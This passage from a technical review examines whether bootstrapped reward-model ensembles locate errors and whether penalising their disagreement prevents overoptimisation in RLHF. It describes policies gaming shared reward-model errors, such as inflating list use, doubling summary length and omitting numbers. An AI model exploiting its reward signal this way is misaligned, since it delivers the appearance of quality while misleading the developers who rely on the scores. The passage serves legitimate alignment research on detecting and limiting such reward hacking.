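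The method was much less useful on real data. Using 80 maths prompts, Afrin and Shihab estimated a variance of about 0.017, but they had to add about 0.61 to allow for sampling error, which made the guarantee too loose to be informative. Reducing the allowance to the size of the estimate would take roughly 100,000 pairs of responses. Finding two suitable ratings is also difficult. Two rating models from different families had a rank correlation of 0.42 on maths problems but −0.21 on open-ended prompts, where developers depend on reward models most because there is no answer key.

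Outside measurements can also determine how much weight each ensemble member receives. *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (Qiao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) does this for process reward models, which score each step of a solution by the probability that it will lead to a correct answer. A language model completes each partial solution many times, and members whose predictions better fit the number of successes receive more weight. For example, 8 successes in 16 completions are about 36 times as likely under a prediction of 0.5 as under a prediction of 0.8. A separate network learns to predict the weights for new problems, and a further adjustment shifts weight towards members that give lower scores.

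Qiao and colleagues added that adjustment because process reward models tend to overestimate success rates when a weaker language model completes the solutions. The overestimate was larger on a dataset unlike the training data. But a weighted average of the members' scores cannot fall below the lowest one. If three members predict success rates of 0.70, 0.75 and 0.80 and the true rate is 0.40, no weighting can bring the estimate below 0.70.

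## Whether disagreement locates the reward model's errors

An ensemble that misses shared error could still be useful if its members disagree most where the reward model is most wrong. Researchers can test this directly by comparing the ensemble variance on each input with the reward model's error, where that error is known. They can test it indirectly by having judges label the pairs with the highest variance and checking whether the reward model improves faster when trained on those labels than on labels for randomly chosen pairs.

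### Bootstrapped reward models with known errors

*Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, by Gleave and Irving, reports both kinds of test and remains the most direct evidence on bootstrapped language reward models. They used human comparisons of Reddit post summaries, 92,858 for training and 50,719 for testing, plus 2,284 comparisons of news summaries as unfamiliar data. The reward models had 117 million, 417 million or 1.3 billion parameters. All members of an ensemble started from the same pretrained language model, each with a new random final layer, and training adjusted the whole network. Each member kept the same weights of 2 or 0 after the first epoch, so it trained on only about half the available pairs, or roughly 46,400 of the full training set.

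In the labelling test, the 417-million-parameter ensemble could receive 4,096 labels. For each label, the program drew 16 unlabelled comparisons at random and picked the one on which the members' predicted probabilities varied most. This did no better than picking at random, and neither did choosing the comparison with a predicted probability closest to 50–50 or the one with the highest reward according to a randomly drawn member. Each member trained on only about 2,048 of the 4,096 labels, although averaging over members should recover most of the lost precision.

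Variance-based selection could have failed even with good uncertainty estimates, for example if all the comparisons were about equally informative. To test the estimates directly, Gleave and Irving trained an oracle reward model on all the human data and treated its predicted probabilities as the truth. They then trained ensembles on labels sampled from the oracle and measured each ensemble's error as the Kullback-Leibler divergence between its probabilities and the oracle's. The rank correlation between ensemble variance and error was 0.25 with three members and at most 0.36 with 42. Since 0.36² is about 0.13, they concluded that variance explains at most 13% of the variation in error.

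Bootstrapping generally gave a slightly higher correlation than varying the seed alone, but the 95% confidence intervals overlapped. Intervals can overlap even when a difference is statistically significant, because two equally precise estimates must differ by 3.9 standard errors before their intervals separate, but by only 2.8 to pass an ordinary significance test. The experiment therefore doesn't rule out a modest benefit from resampling.

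Gleave and Irving suspect that the ensemble members were too similar because they all started from one pretrained model. They suggest pretraining several smaller models instead, but did not test this. Similarity alone would not make the variance wrong, because a developer who collected new comparisons would probably fine-tune the same pretrained model again and get a similar result. Their explanation would hold if the pretrained model gives all members a large common error, which Afrin and Shihab show that disagreement cannot reveal.

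They also point out that judging summaries is a narrow task, on which random selection may be hard to beat. Choosing among existing comparisons could understate the benefit too, since newly written pairs of summaries might be more informative. Christiano and colleagues had some success with variance-based selection in games and simulated robotics, though the results varied considerably between tasks.

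### How high the correlation could have been

A correlation of 0.36 sounds poor, but even a perfect variance estimate would fall well short of 1. The variance gives the typical size of an error, while the actual error is a single random draw. Suppose the error on input i is normal with mean zero and variance sᵢ². Then

log(errorᵢ²) = log sᵢ² + log zᵢ²,

where zᵢ is a standard normal variable. The last term has a standard deviation of about 2.2 and is unrelated to the input. If the variances are log-normal and two thirds of them lie within a factor of two of the median, the true variance has a rank correlation of only about 0.34 with the squared error. If two thirds lie within a factor of ten, the correlation rises to about 0.75. The Kullback-Leibler divergence is roughly proportional to the squared error when errors are small, so similar limits apply to the summary experiment. Without knowing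 how widely the true variances differed there, we can't tell whether 0.36 was far below the maximum or close to it.

The same model suggests that adding members beyond 42 would not have helped much, although Gleave and Irving extrapolate that thousands might be enough. A variance estimated from 42 members has a relative standard error of 22%, so it unsurprisingly did better than the very imprecise estimate from three. But if the true variances typically differ by a factor of two, removing all the remaining noise would raise the correlation only from 0.36 to about 0.38.

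The correlation also depends on which responses the researchers test. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) measures how the disagreement between two reward models trained with different seeds correlates with the score from a "gold" model, which stands for true quality. The correlation was −0.05 on ordinary responses and −0.70 on adversarial responses, which a language model generated to provoke high uncertainty. These figures relate disagreement to quality rather than to error, since a reward model can correctly give a bad response a low score. Still, they fit the idea that disagreement is more informative when it varies widely.

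Disagreement can also track error less well on unfamiliar inputs. *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (2026) tests networks that predict how a simulated environment will change. Disagreement between five seeds correlated with prediction error at 0.678 in situations like the training data, but at only 0.027 when actions were random. A test on one kind of data therefore can't establish how well an ensemble locates errors on another.

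### Comparing methods without resampling

*RewardUQ* compares four ways of estimating a reward model's uncertainty: 20 small heads on a frozen language model, eight LoRA adapters, Monte Carlo dropout, and a single linear head with an approximate Bayesian posterior. None of them resamples the data, so the comparison provides no evidence on bootstrapping, but its metrics show how hard uncertainty estimates are to evaluate.

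Each method gives a response a score r and an uncertainty u, which define an interval from r − βu to r + βu. A prediction counts as confident if the intervals for the two responses don't overlap. Let W be the share of test pairs that the model ranks correctly, and let CT and CF be the shares on which it is confident and right, or confident and wrong. The main ranking score is

CT / (W + 0.2(1 − W)) − CF / ((1 − W) + 0.2W).

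A model that is right on 80% of pairs, confidently right on 40% and confidently wrong on 2%, scores 0.48 − 0.06 = 0.42.

The Bayesian linear head scored highest in most settings, but the ensemble of heads beat it when both were trained on UltraFeedback, a dataset of AI-labelled preferences. The choice of starting model mattered more than the choice of method. Predicted preference probabilities were reasonably accurate for all four methods, with average calibration errors typically below 0.1.

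A model can get a high ranking score without an informative uncertainty estimate. If u were the same for every response, only pairs with a large score gap would count as confident. Those predictions are usually right, so the model could still get a high ranking score. The ranking score also uses each response's uncertainty separately, so it includes offsets that cancel when two responses are compared. On the reasoning questions that Banerjee and colleagues used, with their ten heads and β = 2, a pair would need a score gap of about 8.7 to count as confident, even though twice the standard deviation of the gap was only about 0.6. The penalty in *RewardUQ* that centres scores around zero should reduce this problem.

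The paper also checks whether the upper and lower bounds on preference probabilities contain the observed frequencies. This check penalises bounds that are too narrow but not those that are too wide, so an interval from 0% to 100% would pass. The width also depends on β, which is 2 for the ensemble of heads and 0.5 for the Bayesian head.

### What produced the gains in ActiveUltraFeedback

*ActiveUltraFeedback* seems to contradict the negative result on labelling. With its two best selection rules, language models fine-tuned on 5,000 to 10,000 pairs outperformed models fine-tuned on 60,000 randomly chosen pairs. Reward models improved more gradually and needed about 40,000 pairs to match those trained on a complete dataset of the original response pairs. The ensemble had 20 heads on a frozen reward model and did not use resampling.

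The table shows results for the full set of UltraFeedback prompts. The quality gap is the average difference between the judge's scores for the preferred and rejected responses, on a scale from 1 to 5. The gains are improvements over the starting model. For fine-tuning, they are averaged over four benchmarks, and for reward models, they are measured on RewardBench 2.

| How the two responses are chosen | Use of the ensemble | Quality gap | Fine-tuning gain | Reward-model gain |
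|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | None | 0.96 | 0.046 | 0.278 |
| Most uncertain comparison | Uncertainty | 0.51 | 0.016 | 0.297 |
| Two high random draws | Scores and uncertainty | 0.27 | 0.023 | 0.224 |
| One high and one low random draw | Scores and uncertainty | 2.78 | 0.127 | 0.312 |
| Largest plausible gap | Scores and uncertainty | 2.59 | 0.120 | 0.339 |
| Judge's best and worst of 30 | None | 3.32 | 0.111 | 0.318 |
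| Fixed pair of a small and a large model | None | 1.63 | 0.137 | 0.100 |

The fine-tuning gains come mainly from choosing responses that differ in quality. The largest gain came from always pairing a response from a 0.6-billion-parameter model with one from a 32-billion-parameter model, which uses no uncertainty estimate, although much of that gain came from one benchmark.

For reward models in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, choosing the most uncertain comparison beat random selection by 0.019, just under the paper's 0.02 threshold for significance. On three other collections of prompts, the differences were +0.021, +0.031 and −0.054, so the average advantage over all four was only about 0.004. *ActiveUltraFeedback* therefore largely agrees with Gleave and Irving on whether labelling the most uncertain pairs improves a reward model.

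The two rules that select large gaps did better in the table, but their advantage for reward models is less certain than the table suggests. When the researchers repeated both rules with five seeds, the average reward-model gains were 0.277 and 0.282, close to the 0.278 from the single run of random selection. The repeated runs may have used settings tuned for fine-tuning, which would explain part of the drop. The two rules' average fine-tuning gains, 0.114 and 0.101, remained well above those of random selection.

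It is also unclear how much the uncertainty estimate contributes to these rules' results. The rules also use the ensemble's average scores, and the underlying reward model had already been trained on about 26 million pairs. The obvious control is to pair the responses with the highest and lowest average scores, which amounts to setting β to zero, but the experiments used only β = 1 and β = 2.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Sample-Efficient Alignment for LLMs*, separated the effect of the selection rule from that of the uncertainty estimate by using the same kind of ensemble with three rules for choosing which pairs of responses to label. They trained a one-billion-parameter model to summarise Reddit posts, with another reward model as the judge. Pairing two responses that randomly drawn members scored highly gave the best responses during data collection, but the slowest improvement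 in the final model. Choosing the pair with the most uncertain score difference led to faster improvement. The final model improved fastest under a combined rule, in which a randomly drawn member picked the first response and the program then chose the second to make the comparison as uncertain as possible. An ensemble's disagreement can therefore help in choosing which pairs to label, even if a rule based on disagreement alone is not the best one.

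The available responses also matter. The 30 models in *ActiveUltraFeedback* ranged from 0.5 billion to 671 billion parameters, so large differences in quality were easy to find. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) instead drew all candidate responses from the model being trained. It selected prompts on which that model was uncertain, then pairs of responses with a large gap in the reward implied by that model's probabilities. This brought little or no improvement over random selection, and each cycle took about 20 times as long. The paper did not use ensemble variance, so its result is evidence about large-gap selection among similar responses, not about the quality of an ensemble.

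*Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) reports more accurate reward models from labelling near-ties, the opposite of large-gap selection. Labels on near-ties are noisy, but under the Bradley-Terry model, for a given difference in features, they provide the most information about the score difference. For models that score individual reasoning steps, *Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning* (2025) finds that ensemble disagreement and the uncertainty of the predicted label are complementary.

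The quality of the uncertainty estimate can matter too. In *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026), active selection clearly beat random selection for deep ensembles but not for dropout. But in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, the selection rule and the wide range of responses explain most of the difference from Gleave and Irving's result, and nobody has isolated how much the uncertainty estimate contributed.

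### Calibration, ranking and size

These experiments mix three properties of a good uncertainty estimate, and a wrong perturbation strength affects each one differently.

Calibration means that when a reward model gives responses a 70% chance of being preferred, judges prefer them about 70% of the time. It depends mostly on the ensemble's average prediction, so τ² has little direct effect. In the example with 70 wins in 100 comparisons, averaging the members' probabilities gives 69.8% when τ² = 1, and about 68.5% if the members' scores have nine times the variance around the same average. But a strong perturbation can harm calibration indirectly if members train on too few pairs and so make systematic errors. Gleave and Irving found that their reward models' probabilities were well calibrated even though the variance was a weak guide to error, so good calibration doesn't show that disagreement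 is informative.

Ranking means that inputs with higher variance tend to have larger errors. If all the variance came from the data, changing τ² would multiply every variance by the same factor without changing the ranking. When seed variance is included, a wrong τ² changes the relative weight of data and seed variance and can reverse the order of inputs, as in the earlier example of 90% subsamples.

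The ensemble variance has the right size if it matches the expected squared error, apart from bias. A wrong τ² makes the variance too large or too small. With 90% subsamples and no correction, a nominal 95% interval would cover the truth only about 49% of the time, even with no bias or seed variance. None of the labelling experiments tests whether the variance has the right size. Gleave and Irving's rank correlation doesn't test it either, because the correlation would be the same if every variance were a hundred times larger.

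A test of whether the ensemble variance is the right size must compare it with the right error. Suppose again that data-sampling variance and seed variance are both 0.04. Ten bootstrap members with different seeds then have an expected ensemble variance of 0.08. This equals the error variance of a new model trained once on all the pairs, but the error variance of the ensemble's average is only 0.048. Comparing the ensemble variance with the average's squared error would therefore make a correct estimate of the single model's error variance look 67% too large.

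### An experiment that would settle more

Researchers can use an oracle to label as many new datasets as they need, and so measure data-sampling variance directly. A decisive experiment could combine this measurement with several resampling schemes.

1. Choose an oracle from a different model family, so that the reward models can have realistic shared errors. Collect ten independent sets of prompts and responses and sample labels from the oracle's probabilities.
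2. Train a reward model on each dataset with the same ten seeds. These 100 models show how much scores vary with new data and with new seeds.
3. Take one dataset and draw ten sets each of multinomial, double-or-nothing and Dirichlet weights, all with τ² ≈ 1. Train the same ten seeds on every set, which adds 300 models. The ten models trained on the unweighted dataset already provide the seed-only ensemble.
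4. Test everything on new pairs like the training data and on pairs unlike it, such as much longer responses or a different kind of text.
5. Report calibration, the rank correlation between variance and error, and the ratio of estimated to true variance separately for each kind of data.

Using the same seeds for every resample would show whether a seed's effect changes with the data. An experiment with new seeds for each resample cannot separate that change from ordinary seed variance. The true variances from step 2 would also show how high the rank correlation could have been. With only ten resamples, the variance estimate for a single pair would be rough. Averaging over thousands of test pairs would help, but less than their number suggests, because the same ten resamples affect all of them.

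If the three weighting schemes gave the same variance, and that variance matched the variation across new datasets, the first-order theory would be a good guide to real reward models. But if the variance matched and errors on unfamiliar responses were still much larger than it could explain, the remaining error would be bias. Reducing it would require new comparisons or a different model instead of different weights.

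## Whether penalising ensemble variance prevents overoptimisation

An ensemble that only roughly locates errors could still be useful when developers train a language model against its scores. Overoptimisation happens when the reward-model score of the policy (the model being trained) keeps rising while the quality of its responses stalls or falls. If the gains come from responses that only one or two ensemble members overrate, the members will disagree about those responses, and a penalty on disagreement will lower the reward for them. If every member overrates them by a similar amount, the penalty will be close to zero.

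Developers usually already guard against overoptimisation by subtracting β times the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the policy and the model it started from, so the policy loses reward by moving far from that model. A variance penalty has to improve on what this KL penalty achieves alone.

### Rules for penalising disagreement

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three ways of turning the members' scores r₁, …, r_B into one reward. Writing r̄ for their mean and s² for the ensemble variance, the rules are:

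- the plain mean, r̄
- the mean minus a variance penalty, r̄ − λs²
- the lowest member's score, min r_b.

Eisenstein and colleagues also tried r̄ − s, which is one case of a lower confidence bound, r̄ − ks.

The right λ depends on the scale of the scores. Doubling every score doubles the mean but quadruples the variance, so keeping the same balance requires halving λ but leaving k unchanged. The lowest-score rule has nothing to tune, but it becomes stricter as the ensemble grows. For normally distributed scores, the lowest one is on average 0.85 standard deviations below the mean with three members, 1.16 with five and 1.54 with ten.

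All the cautious rules also need the correction for per-prompt offsets described earlier. Suppose a developer omits it when the offsets have a standard deviation of 2 and the members' remaining disagreement about a response has a standard deviation of 0.3. That disagreement contributes 0.09 to the variance, but with five members, its chance correlation with the offsets adds an error with a standard deviation of about 0.6. The penalty λs² would therefore mostly penalise responses at random.

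### How the resampling scheme changes λ

If a response has data-sampling variance D and seed variance S, the expected ensemble variance is about τ²D + S. The expected penalty is therefore

λτ²D + λS.

If a developer changes the resampling scheme but not λ, the penalty on the data part of the variance changes by a factor of τ². With a lower confidence bound, the penalty changes by a factor of τ when all the variance comes from the data.

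The effect on particular choices can be large. In the earlier example of 90% splits, response A has D = 0.09 and S = 0.01, while response B has D = 0.01 and S = 0.03. The last column shows how far A's mean score must exceed B's for A to have the higher penalised score when λ = 0.5.

| Scheme | τ² | Effective λ on the data part | Lead that A needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonparametric, Bayesian or double-or-nothing bootstrap | 1 | 0.5 | 0.03 |
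| Dirichlet weights with α = 4 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0 |
| 90% subsamples | 0.11 | 0.056 | −0.006 |
| n/2 draws with replacement | 2 | 1 | 0.07 |
| n/10 draws with replacement | 10 | 5 | 0.39 |
| Different seeds only | 0 | 0 | −0.01 |

If the ensemble members are trained on 90% subsamples or differ only in their seeds, A can rank above B even though A's mean score is slightly lower and its total variance is 2.5 times B's, and no positive λ corrects this.

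### A penalty derived from a distribution over rewards

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive a value for λ instead of tuning it. They treat a response's reward as a random variable with distribution p, which an ensemble approximates. An imagined adversary may replace p with a less favourable distribution Q, but pays β times the KL divergence between Q and p for doing so. The worst average reward that the adversary can then produce is

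r̃ = −β log E_p[e^(−r/β)].

If p is normal with mean μ and variance σ², the expectation is exp(−μ/β + σ²/(2β²)), which gives

r̃ = μ − σ²/(2β).

This is the variance penalty with λ = 1/(2β). The other two rules are limits of the same formula, because r̃ approaches the mean as β grows and the lowest score as β shrinks to zero.

The normal approximation can be very inaccurate when β is small. Suppose four members score a response 3 and the fifth scores it −1, so the mean is 2.2 and the variance is 3.2. With β = 1, the exact formula gives 0.54 and the approximation gives 0.60. With β = 0.1, the exact formula gives −0.84, but the approximation gives −13.8, far below any member's score.

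The formula also gives much larger penalties than those that have worked in practice. Coste and colleagues used λ = 0.1 with a KL coefficient of 0.01, for which the formula gives λ = 50. Hahami and colleagues set the adversary's β equal to the KL coefficient for simplicity and note that the two could differ, so their derivation explains the form of the penalty better than its size. Their paper contains no experiments, but it points out that fixing λ makes calibration essential, because tuning λ can no longer correct for a variance of the wrong size. A bootstrap with τ² = 1/9 or τ² = 10 would have this problem.

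### Three or five members

Even with the right τ², a small ensemble gives a noisy penalty. By the formula given earlier, the variance estimate has a relative standard error of 100% with three members and 71% with five. The estimate is less than a quarter of the true variance 22% of the time with three members and 9% of the time with five. These underestimates are a particular problem in policy training, which favours responses with high means and low estimated variances, including those whose estimates are low only by chance.

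Lam (2022), in *A Cheap Bootstrap Method for Fast Inference*, shows how to build a valid confidence interval from very few resamples. Let ψ̂ be the estimate from the original data and ψ*₁, …, ψ*_B the estimates from B resamples. The interval is

ψ̂ ± t_B · S, where S² = (1/B) Σ_b (ψ*_b − ψ̂)²,

and t_B is the critical value of Student's t-distribution with B degrees of freedom. In large samples, the error of ψ̂ and each difference ψ*_b − ψ̂ are independent and have the same normal distribution. Dividing the error by S cancels the unknown standard deviation, leaving a t-distribution that allows for the noise in S.

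In the example with 70 wins in 100 comparisons, suppose three resamples contain 74, 67 and 71 wins. Their score gaps differ from 0.85 by 0.20, −0.14 and 0.05, so S is 0.14. The critical value for three resamples is 3.18, which gives an interval from 0.39 to 1.30, close to the correct 0.42 to 1.28. The usual multiplier of 1.96 would give 0.57 to 1.13, which is much too narrow.

Lam tested the method on 1,000 simulated datasets of 100 observations, estimating a quantile with nominal 95% intervals. With two resamples, the t-based intervals covered the true quantile 93% of the time and conventional standard-error intervals 67%. With five, coverage was 92% and 86%, respectively. In large samples, however, the average t-based interval is 50% wider with three resamples than with an unlimited number, 25% wider with five and 11% wider with ten.

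The method assumes independent observations, an approximately normal estimate and a problem on which the ordinary bootstrap works. Grouped preference pairs therefore still need grouped resampling, and a reward model that fits every label may violate the other two conditions. If τ² is not 1, S must be divided by τ. The seed error in ψ̂ also enters every difference. With D and S both 0.04 and a new seed for each model, the average squared difference is therefore 0.12, while the variance of ψ̂ is 0.08. Lam gives adjusted critical values for estimates that contain both kinds of noise, including averages of networks trained with different seeds.

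The t-distribution solves only part of the problem for policy training. With a fixed number of members, it multiplies every response's margin by the same constant, just as a larger k would, so it does not improve the noisy ranking of responses by uncertainty. The coverage guarantee also applies to a response chosen in advance, but training favours responses whose lower bounds are unusually high.

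### Results from ensembles without resampling

Coste and colleagues tested the penalties with simulated human labels, following a design by Gao, Schulman and Hilton. A seven-billion-parameter "gold" reward model stood in for true quality and labelled the responses to 46,000 prompts. Coste and colleagues ran the main comparisons both with clean labels and with 25% of the labels flipped to imitate human disagreement. Several further tests used only the partly flipped labels. They trained ensembles of five smaller reward models on identical data, varying only the seed. They did not resample because members trained on less data had higher validation loss.

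In the first test, a 1.4-billion-parameter language model wrote up to 12,500 responses per prompt, and the ensemble picked the one it scored highest. With reward models of 44 million parameters, every rule raised the final gold score above that of the average single reward model, by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. The two cautious rules showed no overoptimisation. The plain mean overoptimised with noisy labels but still ended well above a single reward model.

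They also trained the language model for 3,000 steps of proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Here the cautious rules reduced overoptimisation but did not stop it on their own. Adding a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 stopped it with no notable loss of performance. With noisy labels, a single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2, which lowered performance substantially.

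The variance penalty kept the policy away from responses on which the seeds disagreed, as intended. With noisy labels, the ensemble variance grew during PPO to about 2.5 times its starting value when the policy optimised the plain mean, but rose by only about 20% with a penalty of λ = 0.1. Results were similar across a range of λ values. Ensembles of four members did about as well as ensembles of five, but ensembles of three did noticeably worse.

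At the start of PPO, the variance between seeds was already much higher with flipped labels than without them, so errors in the data can raise ensemble variance even without resampling. Each model trained for five epochs, and different seeds may have fitted the wrong labels differently. The experiment can't show whether resampling would have worked better. It also lacked the uneven noise that makes resampling most useful, because labels were flipped at the same rate for all kinds of pair.

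Eisenstein and colleagues reached a less optimistic conclusion using real human preferences. They pretrained five versions of the language model T5 from scratch at each of three sizes and fine-tuned each version with five seeds, giving 25 reward models per task and size. This let them compare five-member ensembles whose members differed in pretraining with ensembles whose members differed only in fine-tuning. They did not resample the preference pairs for either kind, although changing the pretraining seed also changed the text a model was pretrained on.

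The 25 models had almost the same accuracy on ordinary test pairs, but on Reddit summaries, two models with different pretraining picked a different best response out of 16 more than half the time. The largest reward models were also used to choose among sampled summaries, and an even larger reward model compared each chosen summary with one from the original policy. It scored the chosen summary higher on 90% of prompts for the ensemble with different pretraining, 87.3% for the ensemble with different fine-tuning and 85.3% for a single model. Both ensembles used the plain mean of their members' scores, which was usually the best way to combine them or close to it. The cautious rules did slightly better than the mean only with smaller reward models on the summary task, and the lowest-score rule was worse overall.

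Training the policy by reinforcement learning exposed errors that all the ensemble members shared. About 8% of the responses in the assistant training data contained lists, but after training against the ensemble, roughly half of the policy's responses did. Summaries doubled in length and copied longer passages. When the reward was factual consistency, the policy left out numbers, which avoids mistakes but makes summaries less informative. The policy optimised the plain mean, but a variance penalty would have had little effect because every member favoured the same habits.

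### Dividing by the variance

Another approach uses the variance to control how far the policy may move. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* multiplies the KL penalty on each response by the ensemble variance σ². The best policy then gives each response a probability proportional to

π₀(y | x) · exp(r̄ / (βσ²)),

where π₀ is the starting policy. The paper tested this on GPT-2 with the ten heads trained on identical pairs, and trained 80 policies with the variance and 80 without. The share of policies that ended up worse than the starting model, according to a larger reward model, fell from 29% to 5%. The average reward was 0.34 with the variance and 0.31 without, which is not a statistically significant difference. The method made bad outcomes rarer without clearly improving the average one.

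Part of the benefit may come from a stronger KL penalty. The plain version used a coefficient of 1, while the heads' variances on RewardBench averaged between 4 and 6, mostly because of arbitrary offsets. If the variances during training were similar, the new method penalised KL divergence several times more heavily, and an ordinary KL penalty of that size might have reduced the risk too.

Dividing scores by their variance also makes the result depend on where zero lies. Scores of 2 and 4 with variances of 1 and 4 give ratios of 2 and 1, but subtracting 3 from both scores gives −1 and 0.25, which reverses the order. Banerjee and colleagues avoid this by first subtracting the prompt's average score, weighted by 1/σ². They prove that, for small policy updates and normally distributed reward errors with mean zero, the safest way to limit how far the policy moves is to weight its changes by the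 covariance of those errors. Their practical algorithm approximates this by dividing the centred scores by the variance.

They compared it with plain PPO and with Coste and colleagues' penalty, using an ensemble of 20 reward models and the same limits on how far the policy could move. The table gives the probability that the trained policy was worse than the starting one, according to a separate reward model trained on human preferences.

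| Training reward | Pythia-1.4B, tightest limit | Pythia-1.4B, loosest limit | Qwen2.5-7B, tightest limit | Qwen2.5-7B, loosest limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain score | 15.5% | 37.8% | 27.7% | 64.3% |
| Score minus 0.1 × variance | 15.7% | 37.2% | 26.7% | 62.3% |
| Centred score divided by variance | 14.8% | 24.7% | 7.0% | 4.7% |

Subtracting the variance hardly helped. A larger λ might not have helped either, since in simulated choices among 100 options, raising λ from 0.1 to 1 increased the risk from 20% to 33%. If the errors average zero, subtraction only makes uncertain responses less attractive, including the good ones, while division makes the policy respond less to noisy scores. Division has another advantage for resampled ensembles: when the limit on movement is fixed, multiplying every variance by τ² doesn't change the direction of the update, so only the balance between data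 and seed variance matters. But the theory covers only errors that average zero, not a habit that every ensemble member overrates.

*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar weighting without an ensemble. Pan and colleagues' reward model predicts an interval for each score, and responses with wide intervals have less influence on the policy update. To convert an interval to a standard deviation, they divide its full width by the normal critical value, but they should divide the half-width. For normal errors, this makes the noise variance four times too large, which strengthens the correction unnoticed, as a wrong τ² can. The intervals identified reliable scores well in offline tests, but they leave broader tests of policy training to future work.

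### Bootstrapped reward models in *Pessimism's Paradox*

In *Pessimism's Paradox*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) trained three 1.7-billion-parameter reward models on bootstrap samples of the UltraFeedback preference data. They then used the models' mean score as the reward to train a 14-billion-parameter policy on grade-school maths problems. They measured the models' disagreement but did not subtract it from the reward, so the experiment tests what affects bootstrap disagreement, not whether penalising it prevents overoptimisation.

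The policy was first trained with direct preference optimisation, using one of three settings for how closely it should stay to its original version. The most conservative setting produced responses closest to the reward models' training data, with an average distance of 0.163 against 0.175 for the least conservative. Yet the ensemble members disagreed more on those responses, with a standard deviation of 2.09 against 1.80. If this pattern is real, a penalty on disagreement won't reliably keep a policy near the training data.

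The evidence for it is weak. Three conditions have only six possible orders, so a perfect upward trend would arise by chance one time in six. The same three ensemble members score every response, so averaging over many responses does not remove the noise from having so few members. The distance is also a crude measure, because it compares a response with the centre of the training data in one member's internal representation, and a response can be near that centre without resembling any training example.

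Sahoo and colleagues' main claim, that conservative initial training makes later overoptimisation worse, rests on an even weaker measure. They divide the reward-model score and the maths accuracy by their starting values and subtract the second ratio from the first. A positive gap means the reward-model score has grown faster than accuracy, as expected under overoptimisation. The gap was mostly negative. They interpret this as the reward model overestimating performance, although by their own definition a negative gap means the opposite. In the least conservative run, the gap reached −3 million. A starting accuracy of zero could produce such a figure, because the formula then divides by a tiny constant. The reported damage scores of 31, 43 and 146 add up only the positive parts of the gap's curve. The conservative setting also increased the KL penalty during later training, so the runs differed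 in more than their starting points.

### How much optimisation the tests applied

Penalties have worked best when an ensemble chooses among responses from a fixed policy. Choosing the best of n responses moves the output distribution by at most log n − (n − 1)/n in KL divergence. This limit is 8.4 for the 12,500 responses that Coste and colleagues used and 3.2 for the 64 summaries that Eisenstein and colleagues used. Even 12,500 responses are a milder test than they may seem, because they still come from the original policy and the best-of-K bound on score inflation is only about 50% higher than for 64 responses if the errors keep the same variance.

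Reinforcement learning is a harder test because the policy learns to write responses that it would rarely have produced before. Coste and colleagues' PPO runs mostly stayed below a KL divergence of 150, but they estimated KL differently, so this figure is not directly comparable with 8.4. Over 3,000 steps, their variance penalty prevented overoptimisation only when combined with a small KL penalty. In Banerjee and colleagues' tests, the same kind of penalty made almost no difference, however far the policy was allowed to move. Dividing by the variance kept the risk on Qwen2.5-7B at 7% or less at every limit.

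Variance penalties and variance weighting have succeeded only in experiments that measured quality with another reward model. None of these experiments compared, under the same penalty, resampled members with members that differed only in seed. The evidence therefore supports using ensemble variance, alongside a KL penalty, to limit damage from errors on which members differ. It does not show that resampling makes the penalty more effective, or that any variance penalty stops a policy from exploiting an error that all members share.
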